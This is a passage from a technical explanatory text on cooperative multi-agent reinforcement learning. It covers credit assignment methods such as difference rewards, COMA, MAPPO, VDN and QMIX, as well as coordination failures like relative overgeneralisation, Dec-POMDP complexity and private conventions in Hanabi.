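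Coagents can coordinate their random choices in a way that agents acting in parallel cannot. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a meal. One agent picks the drink, vodka or milk, and another picks the food, pickles or cereal. The best plan is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. Two agents that randomise independently with these probabilities will serve a mismatched meal 18% of the time. A coagent network could represent the plan exactly, using a hidden unit that outputs 1 with probability 0.1 and two output units that both take this value as input.

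Another example, taken from Craig Boutilier, shows what gradient learning can and can't be relied on to find. Agent 1 chooses between a safe branch, where both agents earn 5, and a risky one, where they earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. As long as agent 2 picks its first action with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the risky branch is worth at most 5 to agent 1, so agent 1 has no reason to leave the safe one. While agent 1 stays there, agent 2's choice doesn't affect the payoff, so agent 2 has no reason to become more predictable. The agents are then in a Nash equilibrium that earns them half the possible payoff.

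In the experiments, the agents typically drifted towards this equilibrium at first, but all ten runs ended close to 10. Peshkin and colleagues attribute the escape to their policy encoding, which never lets a probability reach 0 or 1. Agent 1 therefore kept trying the risky branch occasionally, which gave agent 2 a slight reason to settle on one action.

Peshkin and colleagues also had two agents learn a small football game against one opponent with a fixed strategy. Each agent observed only the neighbouring cells and who had the ball. The distributed gradient learners did considerably better than a central Q-learner with the same limited observations, which was erratic and sometimes ended with a bad policy. Without the option to pass, the team did significantly worse against a greedy opponent and a defensive one, which is evidence that the agents had learned to cooperate. Passing made no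 difference against a random opponent.

*Backpropagation Through Agents* (2024) presents a more recent alternative, in which agents learn from more than their own experience. The members of a cooperative team choose their actions in sequence, and later agents send gradients back to earlier ones. An earlier agent's update then includes an extra term for how its action changed its teammates' actions, whereas coagents learn about such effects only through the reward.

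### Where the guarantee ends

Gradient learning improves a policy through small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves. Peshkin and colleagues show that every strict Nash equilibrium, where any agent that deviates alone lowers the return, is a local optimum for gradient learning, but not every local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Gradient learning can stop where every small change to one agent's policy lowers the return, even though a large change to that policy would raise it.

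The convergence result guarantees only that the gradient goes to zero, which doesn't ensure even a local optimum. In the pure coordination game, the gradient is zero at the equilibrium where both agents choose each action with equal probability. Any small change that makes both favour the same action would raise the return. The randomness of sampled updates will usually produce such a change, but the result doesn't guarantee it.

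The theorem also requires each coagent to make random choices. Shokrian Zini and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover a version of the option-critic with a learned attention mechanism, because the mechanism computes a fixed function of its input. They suggest making the mechanism random so that the theorem would apply.

The condition most important to the choice between shared and separate objectives is that every coagent learn from the same reward. Shokrian Zini and colleagues include this condition in their definition. Their proof computes the value of one coagent's output by averaging over the values of what the next coagent might do with it, which makes sense only if both values measure the same return. They name Hierarchical Actor-Critic as a design that doesn't meet the condition. Each policy in its hierarchy sets a goal for the policy below, which is rewarded for getting close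 to that goal, often with some of the environment's reward mixed in. Such a system may learn well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that its policies together follow the gradient of the return.

In the two-unit example, a private reward can lower the network's return. Suppose the hidden unit earned a private reward of 1 whenever it output 0. Its expected private return would be $1 - p$, with a gradient of −1, while the network's return has a gradient of +0.5. The unit would follow its own gradient correctly and drive $p$ to zero. If the output unit did not change, the network's expected return would fall from 0.55 to 0.3.

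## How does each agent learn what it contributed to a shared reward?

When all agents receive the same reward, each has to learn how much its own actions contributed to it, which is called the credit assignment problem. Broadcasting the reward to every agent gives each one the right update on average, as the coagent policy gradient theorem shows. But in a single episode, the reward also depends on what the other agents did, which adds noise to each agent's update. Agents in larger teams need more episodes to average out this noise.

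### One agent among a hundred

Suppose that 100 agents each toss a fair coin to choose between a right and a wrong action, and that the team's reward is the number of right choices. Let $X_j$ be 1 if agent $j$ chooses rightly and 0 if it does not, so that

$$R = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_{100}.$$

Each $X_j$ has a variance of 0.25. Since the agents choose independently, the variance of $R$ is 25, and agent 1's choice explains 1% of it. The other 99 choices typically push the reward about 5 points above or below its average, while agent 1's choice changes it by 1 point.

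Let $p$ be agent 1's probability of choosing correctly. Raising $p$ by 0.01 raises the expected reward by 0.01, so the true gradient is 1. REINFORCE estimates this gradient by multiplying the reward by +2 after a correct choice and by −2 after a wrong one. The reward is near 50 either way, so each sample is close to +100 or −100, and the agent has to average a very large number of samples to estimate the gradient accurately.

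Algorithms reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the agent's own action. Here +2 and −2 are equally likely, so anything that both of them multiply cancels out. The amount of noise that remains depends heavily on the baseline:

| What the agent multiplies by ±2 | Variance of one sample | Episodes for a standard error of 0.1 |
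|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 10,099 | about 1,010,000 |
| $R - 50$ | 99 | 9,900 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 100 |
| $X_1 - 0.5$ | 0 | 1 |

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) treats the plain shared reward as the case where the baseline is zero, and derives the constant baseline that minimises the variance. In this example, that constant is the average reward of 50. Even then the variance is 99, or $N-1$ for a team of $N$, because a constant cannot cancel the variation in teammates' actions from episode to episode. Freed and colleagues likewise describe credit assignment in terms of a signal-to-noise ratio that falls as the team grows.

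### Noise in coagent networks

Thomas measured this noise in a network of three modules that moves an agent across a 10-by-10 grid. Every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a corner. Two hidden modules read the agent's position and each output a 0 or a 1, and an output module picks one of four directions with the help of these signals. After each step, a critic broadcasts the temporal-difference error

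$$\delta = r - \hat{J} + V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\hat{J}$ is its estimate of the average reward per step and $V$ its estimate of how good each state is. With a step size $\beta$, a module $i$ that turned input $x_i$ into output $u_i$ then applies this local rule:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta\, \delta\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \ln \pi_i(u_i \mid x_i).$$

An ordinary actor-critic uses the same $\delta$ but multiplies it by $\nabla_{\theta_i} \ln \pi(a \mid s)$, the gradient for the whole network. Computing that gradient requires knowing every module's parameters and how the modules connect. The two updates have the same mean, but the ordinary one has the advantage of averaging over all the signals the hidden modules might have sent, while the local rule uses only the signals they did send.

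Thomas measured a clearly higher variance with the local rule for the two hidden modules and about the same variance for the output module. The output module determines the move directly, but the hidden modules affect the move only through the output module's random choice, so the same hidden signal can lead to different moves and different errors.

Thomas therefore suggests exploring less. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, a module takes its most probable output and doesn't update, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it samples an output from its policy and learns from the result. When $\varepsilon$ is small, two modules are unlikely to explore at the same time. Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduced the variance, but each module also learned from fewer steps.

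To measure how much the noise slows learning, Thomas tuned both methods and averaged their rewards over 10,000 runs of 75 episodes each. The method with full gradient information averaged −23.13 per episode and the local rule −29.15, or about 23 and 29 steps. Versions that follow the natural gradient, which corrects for how the policy is parameterised, were closer, at −24.91 and −28.32. These averages exclude the roughly one run in 500 in which learning went badly wrong. A random policy averages below −5,000, so the local rule achieved most of the improvement that the full gradient did. Tuning offset part of the noise by making the output module's choices much less random relative to those of the hidden modules.

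Three modules are too few to show how well the method works in large networks, where the variance is higher. Kostas and colleagues later tested 40 coagents on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that must learn to walk. Its state has 111 numbers and its action has eight. In the first layer, 32 coagents received the state and each output −1 or 1. In the second, eight coagents received these 32 signals, and each chose one of 11 settings for its part of the action. The policy learned without backpropagation, but the critic, an ordinary neural network, used it.

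The coagent networks reached a mean return of 4,187 over 100 trials. For comparison, Kostas and colleagues trained 30 agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, and these averaged 5,742. Judging from recordings of the robot, a return of about 2,600 corresponds to a reasonable walk, so the coagents learned the task despite the noise. The gap to PPO does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the PPO implementation also learned from the same data several times and had many engineering refinements that the coagent network lacked.

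### Difference rewards

Since the noise comes from the broadcast, a designer can instead give each learner a signal of its own, as Weight Maximization does for the hidden units of a network and difference rewards do for the members of a team. A difference reward is the team's reward minus what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it in a form equivalent to

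$$D_i = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - r\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)\big),$$

where $c_i$ is agent $i$'s default action and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ lists what the others did. If the default in the example above is the wrong action, the other 99 choices appear in both terms and cancel, leaving $D_1 = X_1$. The variance of a gradient sample falls from 10,099 to 1.

The second term does not depend on what agent $i$ does, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. The agents now have separate rewards, but they play a potential game whose common function is the team's reward. This holds exactly for a single decision. Over many steps, an agent's action also changes the states in which later comparisons are made, so a difference reward calculated over only one step can miss delayed effects.

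Difference rewards can also seem to divide credit oddly. If two equally strong robots are both needed to lift an apple worth 1, removing either one loses the apple, so each gets a difference reward of 1. If a third, equally strong robot helps, removing any one robot changes nothing, so all three get 0. These rewards correctly measure what each robot could change by acting alone, but they don't help a team discover an action that is rewarded only when several agents take it together. A variant called D++ addresses this by adding imagined copies of an agent and measuring how the team's score changes.

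The main obstacle is computing the second term, which describes something that did not happen. This usually requires one extra simulation per agent, in a simulator that can return to the same moment. It also requires a sensible default action, which may be hard to choose.

When each agent's rewards are visible and the team maximises their total, some of the noise can be removed without such simulation. Freed and colleagues remove from agent $i$'s update the rewards of all agents whose future rewards agent $i$ cannot affect. For example, a car that is about to collide with another doesn't need to learn from what happens to cars on a different road. Removing these rewards leaves the average update unchanged if the algorithm identifies them correctly. Freed and colleagues infer which rewards to remove from the critic's attention weights, which measure how much its prediction for one agent relies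 on another agent's action.

### Central training with separate execution

Centralised training with decentralised execution pools the agents' observations during training but not afterwards. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the learning algorithm may also use every agent's actions. A critic suits this arrangement because the agents no longer need it once training ends.

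Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) is the simplest widely used example. A central critic estimates the value $V(s)$ of the whole situation. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better the return was than the critic predicted, and agent $i$ raises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i \hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid o_i)}.$$

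Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes, and the clipping removes the incentive to move the policy far in one update. With a shared reward, $\hat{A}_t$ is the same number for every agent. MAPPO therefore removes the noise from some situations being better than others, but not the noise from teammates' choices. In the example with 100 agents, it would subtract 50 and leave a variance of 99. It works well if the designer can observe the full state during training and the state explains most of the variation in the return.

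In independent PPO, each agent trains its own critic on its own observations instead of using a central critic, even when all agents share the same reward. According to *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), this scales better when observations are large, because no single network grows with the number of agents, but it offers no guarantee against credit assignment problems.

### COMA: a learned counterfactual

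Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), the method that Foerster and colleagues introduced, uses a central critic to estimate what a difference reward would otherwise need a simulator for. The critic learns $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$, the expected return after the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. Agent $i$'s advantage compares the action it took with an average over the actions it might have taken, while everyone else's actions stay the same:

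$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. No default action is necessary, because the agent's own policy provides the comparison. In the earlier example a perfect critic would give $X_1 - 0.5$, so every single sample would equal the true gradient.

The subtraction does not bias the update. Write $b$ for the sum, which does not depend on the action that agent $i$ happened to take. Its average contribution is

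$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, \nabla \ln \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, b = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Foerster and colleagues limit the number of outputs the critic needs by giving it the other agents' actions as input and having it output one value for each action of agent $i$. With eight agents and 20 actions each, the critic needs 20 outputs instead of $20^8$, or 25.6 billion.

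They tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. All agents received the same reward. These are the average percentages of battles won, with the better of two variants in the first two columns:

| Units on each side | Independent actor-critics | Central critic without COMA's baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
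| Five marines | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| Five wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| Two dragoons, three zealots | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA won most often on every map. On three of the four maps, though, its lead over independent learners came more from the central critic than from the counterfactual baseline.

### Checking the critic against replayed fires

COMA depends on its critic accurately estimating the value of actions that the agents didn't take. Foerster and colleagues could not check these estimates directly, because StarCraft could not return to an earlier moment and try those actions. For *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) built a simulator that can save any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and rerun it with one action changed. In the simulator, eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft)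 fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid.

Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each of four learning signals, using MAPPO throughout. The difference reward came from replaying one step without the agent's water drop or firebreak. A local reward paid each agent for every cell it treated on or next to the fire. The score measures how long the land burned, so lower is better:

| Learning signal | Burn score |
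|---|---|
| COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% |

The difference reward beat all three alternatives on each of the eight random seeds. It is more useful than the local reward because it measures contribution and not just activity. The local reward gives credit to two agents for treating the same cell, and gives credit for work that saves nothing. Replaying each step with the same random spread of the fire was also important. With a fresh random draw, the variance of the difference reward was 934 times as high, and in almost half of the samples, fighting the fire wrongly appeared to have made it worse.

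The COMA-style critics' predictions explained 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's return, but the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, depending on how often Moghaddasi repeated each replay. How a fire develops depends far more on its current state than on one agent's next action, so a critic can predict the return accurately and still be wrong about the small differences between actions. The same could happen with the 100 agents. If the reward is 50, a prediction that is off by 1 has an error of only 2%, but that error is as large as the most agent 1 can contribute.

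The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training. Exaggerated credit would do little harm by itself, because PPO rescales the advantages, but ranking the actions in the wrong order would be harmful. The replays were too noisy to show how accurate the ranking was. Half of the policies trained with these critics had also become unable to change. Removing the cause did not help the COMA-style teams, which still lost slightly more land to fire than teams with the shared reward.

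### Value decomposition

Q-learning offers another route. A central action-value function $Q_{\text{tot}}$ could learn from the shared reward, but finding the best joint action would mean searching through every combination. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that it is approximately a sum with one term per agent:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

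Value-decomposition networks (VDN) add together the values $Q_i$ estimated by each agent's network. The algorithm compares this sum with the team's reward plus the estimated value of what follows, and passes the error back through the addition to each network. Each $Q_i$ comes to track the part of the return that agent $i$'s observations and actions help to predict, even though no agent receives a reward of its own. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, which also maximises the sum.

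The assumption fails when the agents' contributions interact. If two robots earn 1 for lifting an apple together and 0 otherwise, a sum that fits the three cases in which at least one robot lifts must predict −1 when neither does. QMIX, which Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe in full, replaces the sum with a neural network whose weights are never negative and depend on the state. It requires only that

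$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

If raising an agent's own value never lowers the team's value, each agent can still choose its best action separately. This condition allows the team's value in the two-robot example to be the product of the robots' non-negative values, which equals 1 only when both lift.

QMIX still cannot represent a task in which an agent's better action depends on what the others do at the same moment. In the pure coordination game, where two agents earn 10 for matching and 0 otherwise, agent 1 would need a higher value for A when agent 2 plays A and for B when agent 2 plays B. It has only one value for each action, so it cannot have both. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can prevent QMIX from learning the best policy, especially when the agents explore a lot.

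### Lazy agents

Some agents stop contributing and rely on their teammates. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem and illustrate it with two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. One happens to become the better scorer. The team then does worse on average when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

Suppose the stronger player scores from 60% of chances and the weaker from 20%. A shot by the weaker player then yields 0.4 fewer goals on average than a pass to the stronger one, even if practice would eventually have made the weaker player the better scorer. More accurate credit does not solve this. A difference reward with passing as the default action would also be −0.4, because the shot does hurt the team at that point in training. The team is stuck near a local optimum in which the stronger player takes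 all the shots.

Noise can make agents lazy too. An idle agent receives the full team reward whenever its teammates do well, and may need very many episodes to learn that its own effort would have increased that reward. Difference rewards help because, if the default action is to do nothing, an idle agent earns exactly zero. Teams of language models can also have lazy members.

Sunehag and colleagues found laziness both in a central controller and in some of their own value-decomposition network (VDN) agents. In one of their games, two agents fetch objects through a narrow corridor, and the best plan is for one to go out while the other returns. VDN agents with separate networks had the lazy agent problem. When the agents shared network weights, each could use what the other learned, and agents that also received a label for their role learned the task perfectly. But sharing weights caused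 problems in another game, where one player's actions earned the team ten times as much as the other's.

### Credit for sub-teams

Most of these methods treat the team as one group. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to get agents to split into smaller groups that each handle part of a task. They borrow the nucleolus from cooperative game theory, a way of dividing a payoff so that no group has much reason to complain. If $u(C)$ is what a group $C$ could earn alone and $x_i$ is what agent $i$ receives, the group's complaint, or excess, is

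$$e(C, x) = u(C) - \sum_{i \in C} x_i.$$

The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Suppose three agents earn 12 together, agents 1 and 2 could earn 10 without agent 3, and every other smaller group would earn nothing. An equal split gives the pair 8, so its excess is $10 - 8 = 2$. The nucleolus is (5.5, 5.5, 1), which gives both the pair and agent 3 an excess of −1, so neither would gain by leaving.

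Li and colleagues divide the team's estimated return in this way and add the largest excess to Q-learning as a constraint. Their method therefore depends on a second network's estimates of what each of the $2^N$ possible groups could achieve.

The nucleolus method had the highest win rates overall in a comparison with VDN, QMIX and two other methods on six maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of battles against the game's built-in opponent. Its advantage was clearest where the agents were outnumbered. With eight marines against nine, it won almost 80% of battles, VDN about 50% and QMIX about 40%. On the hardest map, called Corridor, it won over 90% and VDN almost 80%, while QMIX never got above 20%. In a separate game where eight predators hunt four prey, the nucleolus method learned faster, but QMIX performed best in the end. The comparison included no independent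 learners.

### How the methods compare

The early papers reported that their methods had large advantages over independent learners. VDN clearly outperformed independent learners in two-player grid games, and Rashid and colleagues report that QMIX beat independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA on the StarCraft challenge. Later results depend much more on the benchmark.

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 algorithms on tasks where a team faces no opponent. These include level-based foraging (the apple-collecting game described earlier) and Pressure Plate, where agents must stand on plates to open doors for one another. The table gives some of the algorithms' average returns. QPLEX is a more flexible successor to QMIX, and MAA2C is a simpler relative of MAPPO that also has a central critic.

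| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents, 12×12 grid | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Foraging, 7 agents, 30×30 grid | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −211 | −652 | −282 | −136 | −4,392 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −3,462 | −5,184 | −547 | −494 | −12,360 |
| Cooperative Pong, 2 agents | 200 | 198 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

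Value decomposition did well with two agents and poorly with six or seven, although the larger teams also had larger maps to explore. COMA, the only one of the five methods that explicitly computes credit for each agent, was among the worst overall, which fits what Moghaddasi found about its critics. MAPPO and MAA2C held up best as teams grew, although they give every agent the same advantage estimate. These results come from five random seeds per task and mostly default settings, so careful tuning might change some of the rankings.

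Papadopoulos and colleagues left out independent learners, but *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, includes them in its comparison. Independent PPO and MAPPO both did well in most scenarios, and independent PPO beat MAPPO in three of them. A central critic uses more information, but it can also generalise poorly or give misleading estimates. Among methods based on Q-learning, QMIX beat independent learners in several scenarios. These results support learning to divide the shared reward in Q-learning more strongly than they support using a central critic in PPO.

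## Why do agents with one shared objective still fail to coordinate?

A team can still fail to coordinate even if every agent knows exactly how much its own action added to the shared reward, because that amount depends on what its teammates do. In the pure coordination game, for example, playing A earns 10 only if the other agent also plays A. The agents therefore have to reach the same equilibrium, and preferably a good one. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection.

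Agents that learn at the same time usually solve the easiest coordination problems. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) had pairs of Q-learners play the pure coordination game repeatedly while exploring less and less. The pairs learned to match within about 50 rounds, and each of the two equilibria came up in about half of the trials. Learning is much less reliable when the best pair of actions is also the riskiest.

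### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows this with three actions per agent. Both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both play A. At the start of learning, though, each agent has a partner that acts more or less at random. Agent 1's average rewards are then

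$$A: \frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} = -6.33, \qquad B: \frac{-30 + 7 + 6}{3} = -5.67, \qquad C: \frac{0 + 0 + 5}{3} = 1.67.$$

Agent 2's averages, taken over the columns, are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore come to prefer C and first settle on the safe pair (C, C), which gives a reward of 5.

The agents don't stay at (C, C), because it is not an equilibrium. Once agent 2 nearly always plays C, agent 1 can earn 6 by switching to B. Agent 2 can then earn 7 by switching to B as well. They stay at (B, B), since an agent that tries A alone gets −30. If agent 2 mixed only A and B, it would have to play A more than 73% of the time before A became agent 1's best reply. The learners in Claus and Boutilier's experiment moved from 5 to 7 in this way and stayed there.

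This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average against arbitrary choices by the partner. It requires at least three actions per agent, because with two actions each and a common reward, averaging over random play can't make both agents prefer the worse equilibrium.

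Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, report that plain Q-learners found the pair that pays 11 in only 16% of 500 runs, even with an exploration schedule tuned to suit them. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found that value-based and policy-gradient methods that use neural networks can suffer from the same problem in larger tasks.

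### Knowing what the partner did

The learners described so far record only their own actions and the rewards that followed. A joint-action learner also observes its partner's actions. It keeps a separate value for each of the nine pairs in the climbing game, so it can learn that (A, A) pays 11. It also counts how often the partner has chosen each action, and uses these frequencies to value its own options:

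$$EV(a_1) = \sum_{a_2} Q(a_1, a_2)\, \Pr(a_2).$$

If the partner has played each action a third of the time, the value of A is −6.33, as before. The learner's estimates include the good outcome, but it still weights that outcome by how often the partner has played the action that leads to it. Accordingly, Claus and Boutilier found that joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent ones. Joint-action learners could also be slow to adapt, because their counts covered a long history and a partner had to repeat a new behaviour many times before the counts reflected it.

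A central critic, which receives every agent's actions during training, has the same limitation. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in the climbing game, the expected policy gradient is the same with a central critic as with a separate critic for each agent. The central critic can distinguish (A, A) from (A, B), but each agent's update averages over the actions its partner currently takes.

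The number of joint actions grows so quickly with the size of the team that storing a value for each one soon becomes impractical. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a version of the climbing game with more agents, in which the top reward required all of them to choose the same action. A neural network that estimated the value of each joint action separately failed to learn these values in the available training time.

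Joint values are more useful when agents do more than average them. Claus and Boutilier tested this in a penalty game with two good pairs of actions that give a reward of 10, a safe pair that gives 2, and a penalty of 10 when the agents aim for different good pairs. With ordinary exploration, the agents sometimes settled on the safe pair. When they blended an action's average value with its value if the partner cooperated perfectly, they always settled on a good pair. Agents that used only the value under perfect cooperation did badly, because both good pairs looked equally attractive and the agents had no way to choose the same one.

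### Forgiving the partner's mistakes

Optimism can also help agents that can't see each other's actions. An optimistic learner remembers the highest reward each action has brought and attributes anything lower to a partner's mistake. In the climbing game, its estimates for A, B and C become 11, 7 and 5, so both agents choose A. To avoid mismatches between equally good equilibria, each agent keeps its current choice until another action's estimate is strictly higher. Matignon and colleagues report a proof that this method finds the best joint policy in any cooperative Markov game without randomness in its rewards or transitions.

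Noisy rewards mislead optimistic learners. In one variant of the climbing game, (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner eventually receives 14, rates B above A and never lowers its estimate.

Hysteretic learners are a compromise. They use a learning rate $\alpha$ for rewards above the current estimate and a smaller rate $\beta$ for rewards below it:

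$$Q(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)] & \text{if } r \ge Q(a), \\ Q(a) + \beta\,[r - Q(a)] & \text{if } r < Q(a). \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and the partner acts at random. The estimate settles roughly where the expected increases and decreases balance, which gives these values for agent 1:

| Agent 1's action | Average | Hysteretic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
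| A | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| B | −5.67 | 4.76 | 7 |
| B, if (B, B) pays 14 or 0 | −5.67 | 6.13 | 14 |
| C | 1.67 | 4.17 | 5 |

The hysteretic learner ranks A first in both versions, although noise leaves it only a small margin. Matignon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. The table gives the share of runs that ended at (A, A), with a dash where they ran no test:

| Learner | Exact rewards | Noise in one cell | Noise in every cell |
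|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% | – | – |
| Optimistic | 100% | 7% | – |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ estimates how often an action yields its highest reward and gives that reward more weight if it is common. It did best, but it only works in games with a single state.

Lenient learners change over time. They ignore most bad rewards early on, when partners are still exploring, and later take account of nearly all of them, so that their estimates approach the true averages. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature $T$ that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% whenever the agent picks that action. A reward below the current estimate counts with probability

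$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)}.$$

With $\theta = 1$, this is 2% at first and about 63% after 780 tries.

It is hard to choose how quickly an agent should become less lenient. An agent that becomes strict too early falls back into relative overgeneralisation, and one that stays lenient too long is misled by noise. Wei and Luke tuned $\theta$ to ten million for exact rewards, 1,000 for noise in one cell and 10 for noise in every cell. The right amount of leniency therefore depends on how noisy the game is, which a new learner doesn't know. None of the methods they compared fully solved the version with noise in every cell.

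A designer who controls the rewards can also make the task easier at first. Shi and Liu train a team on versions of the task with altered rewards, then transfer its value estimates and stored experience to the original task. With this training, QMIX and two policy-gradient methods overcame severe relative overgeneralisation.

Coordination also depends on what agents can see when they choose. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned the climbing game into a grid world where two firefighters each make one irrevocable choice before fighting a fire. Hysteretic and lenient learners mostly did well when the firefighters could see each other choose, but settled on worse joint policies when they could not. The paper also introduced a method that discards episodes with unusually low rewards, since these probably came from miscoordination.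 This method consistently found the best joint policy in both layouts.

### When each agent sees only part of the situation

The usual model for a team with separate observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It takes a fully cooperative Markov game and adds:

- a set of possible observations for each agent;
- an observation function $O(o_1, \dots, o_N \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$, which gives the probability of what each agent observes after joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads to state $s'$.

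Each agent chooses its actions from its own history of observations, and the team tries to maximise its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove how hard it is to find the best joint policy in the worst case, even for a planner that knows all the rules. They assume fewer steps than states:

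| Who decides | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | The full state | P-complete |
| One central controller | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Each a different part | NEXP-complete |

The time needed to solve the first problem grows polynomially with its size. The known exact methods for the second take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can exist for the third, and that any method will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case.

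Their proof uses a tiling puzzle that shows where the extra difficulty comes from. The environment picks two positions on a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position, and the team loses a point if the answers break the rules. For example, neighbouring tiles must be compatible, and both agents must name the same tile if they see the same position. A central controller could look at both positions and pick two tiles that fit. Separate agents don't know which position the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the entire grid in advance.

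The number of policies grows extremely fast even in small problems. If an agent makes five decisions and receives one of two observations between consecutive decisions, it can face $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ different histories. With two actions to choose from, the agent has $2^{31}$ policies, and two such agents have $2^{62}$ joint policies, or more than four quintillion.

According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem becomes easier if the agents don't affect one another's transitions or observations and their combined observations reveal the full state. It is then NP-complete, which is still hard in the worst case, and many tasks that need teamwork don't meet these conditions.

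### Private conventions

When agents know different things, an action can also serve as a signal. The card game Hanabi is a popular test of this because players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they build five stacks in the right order, for at most 25 points, and can give a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. A hint is more useful if the players share a convention, such as "a colour hint means you should save this card".

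Agents that train together invent conventions, many of which are arbitrary. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one agent hints at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. Another agent, trained separately with the same algorithm, takes that hint as an instruction to play the second card. Each agent's convention works well with the partner it trained with, but the two conventions are incompatible.

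Researchers measure this coordination failure by comparing two scores. The self-play score is what agents earn with the partners they trained with, and the cross-play score is what they earn with agents from separate training runs. A self-play score above the cross-play score is evidence of private conventions. Zero-shot coordination is the task of scoring well with unfamiliar partners without first practicing together or agreeing on conventions.

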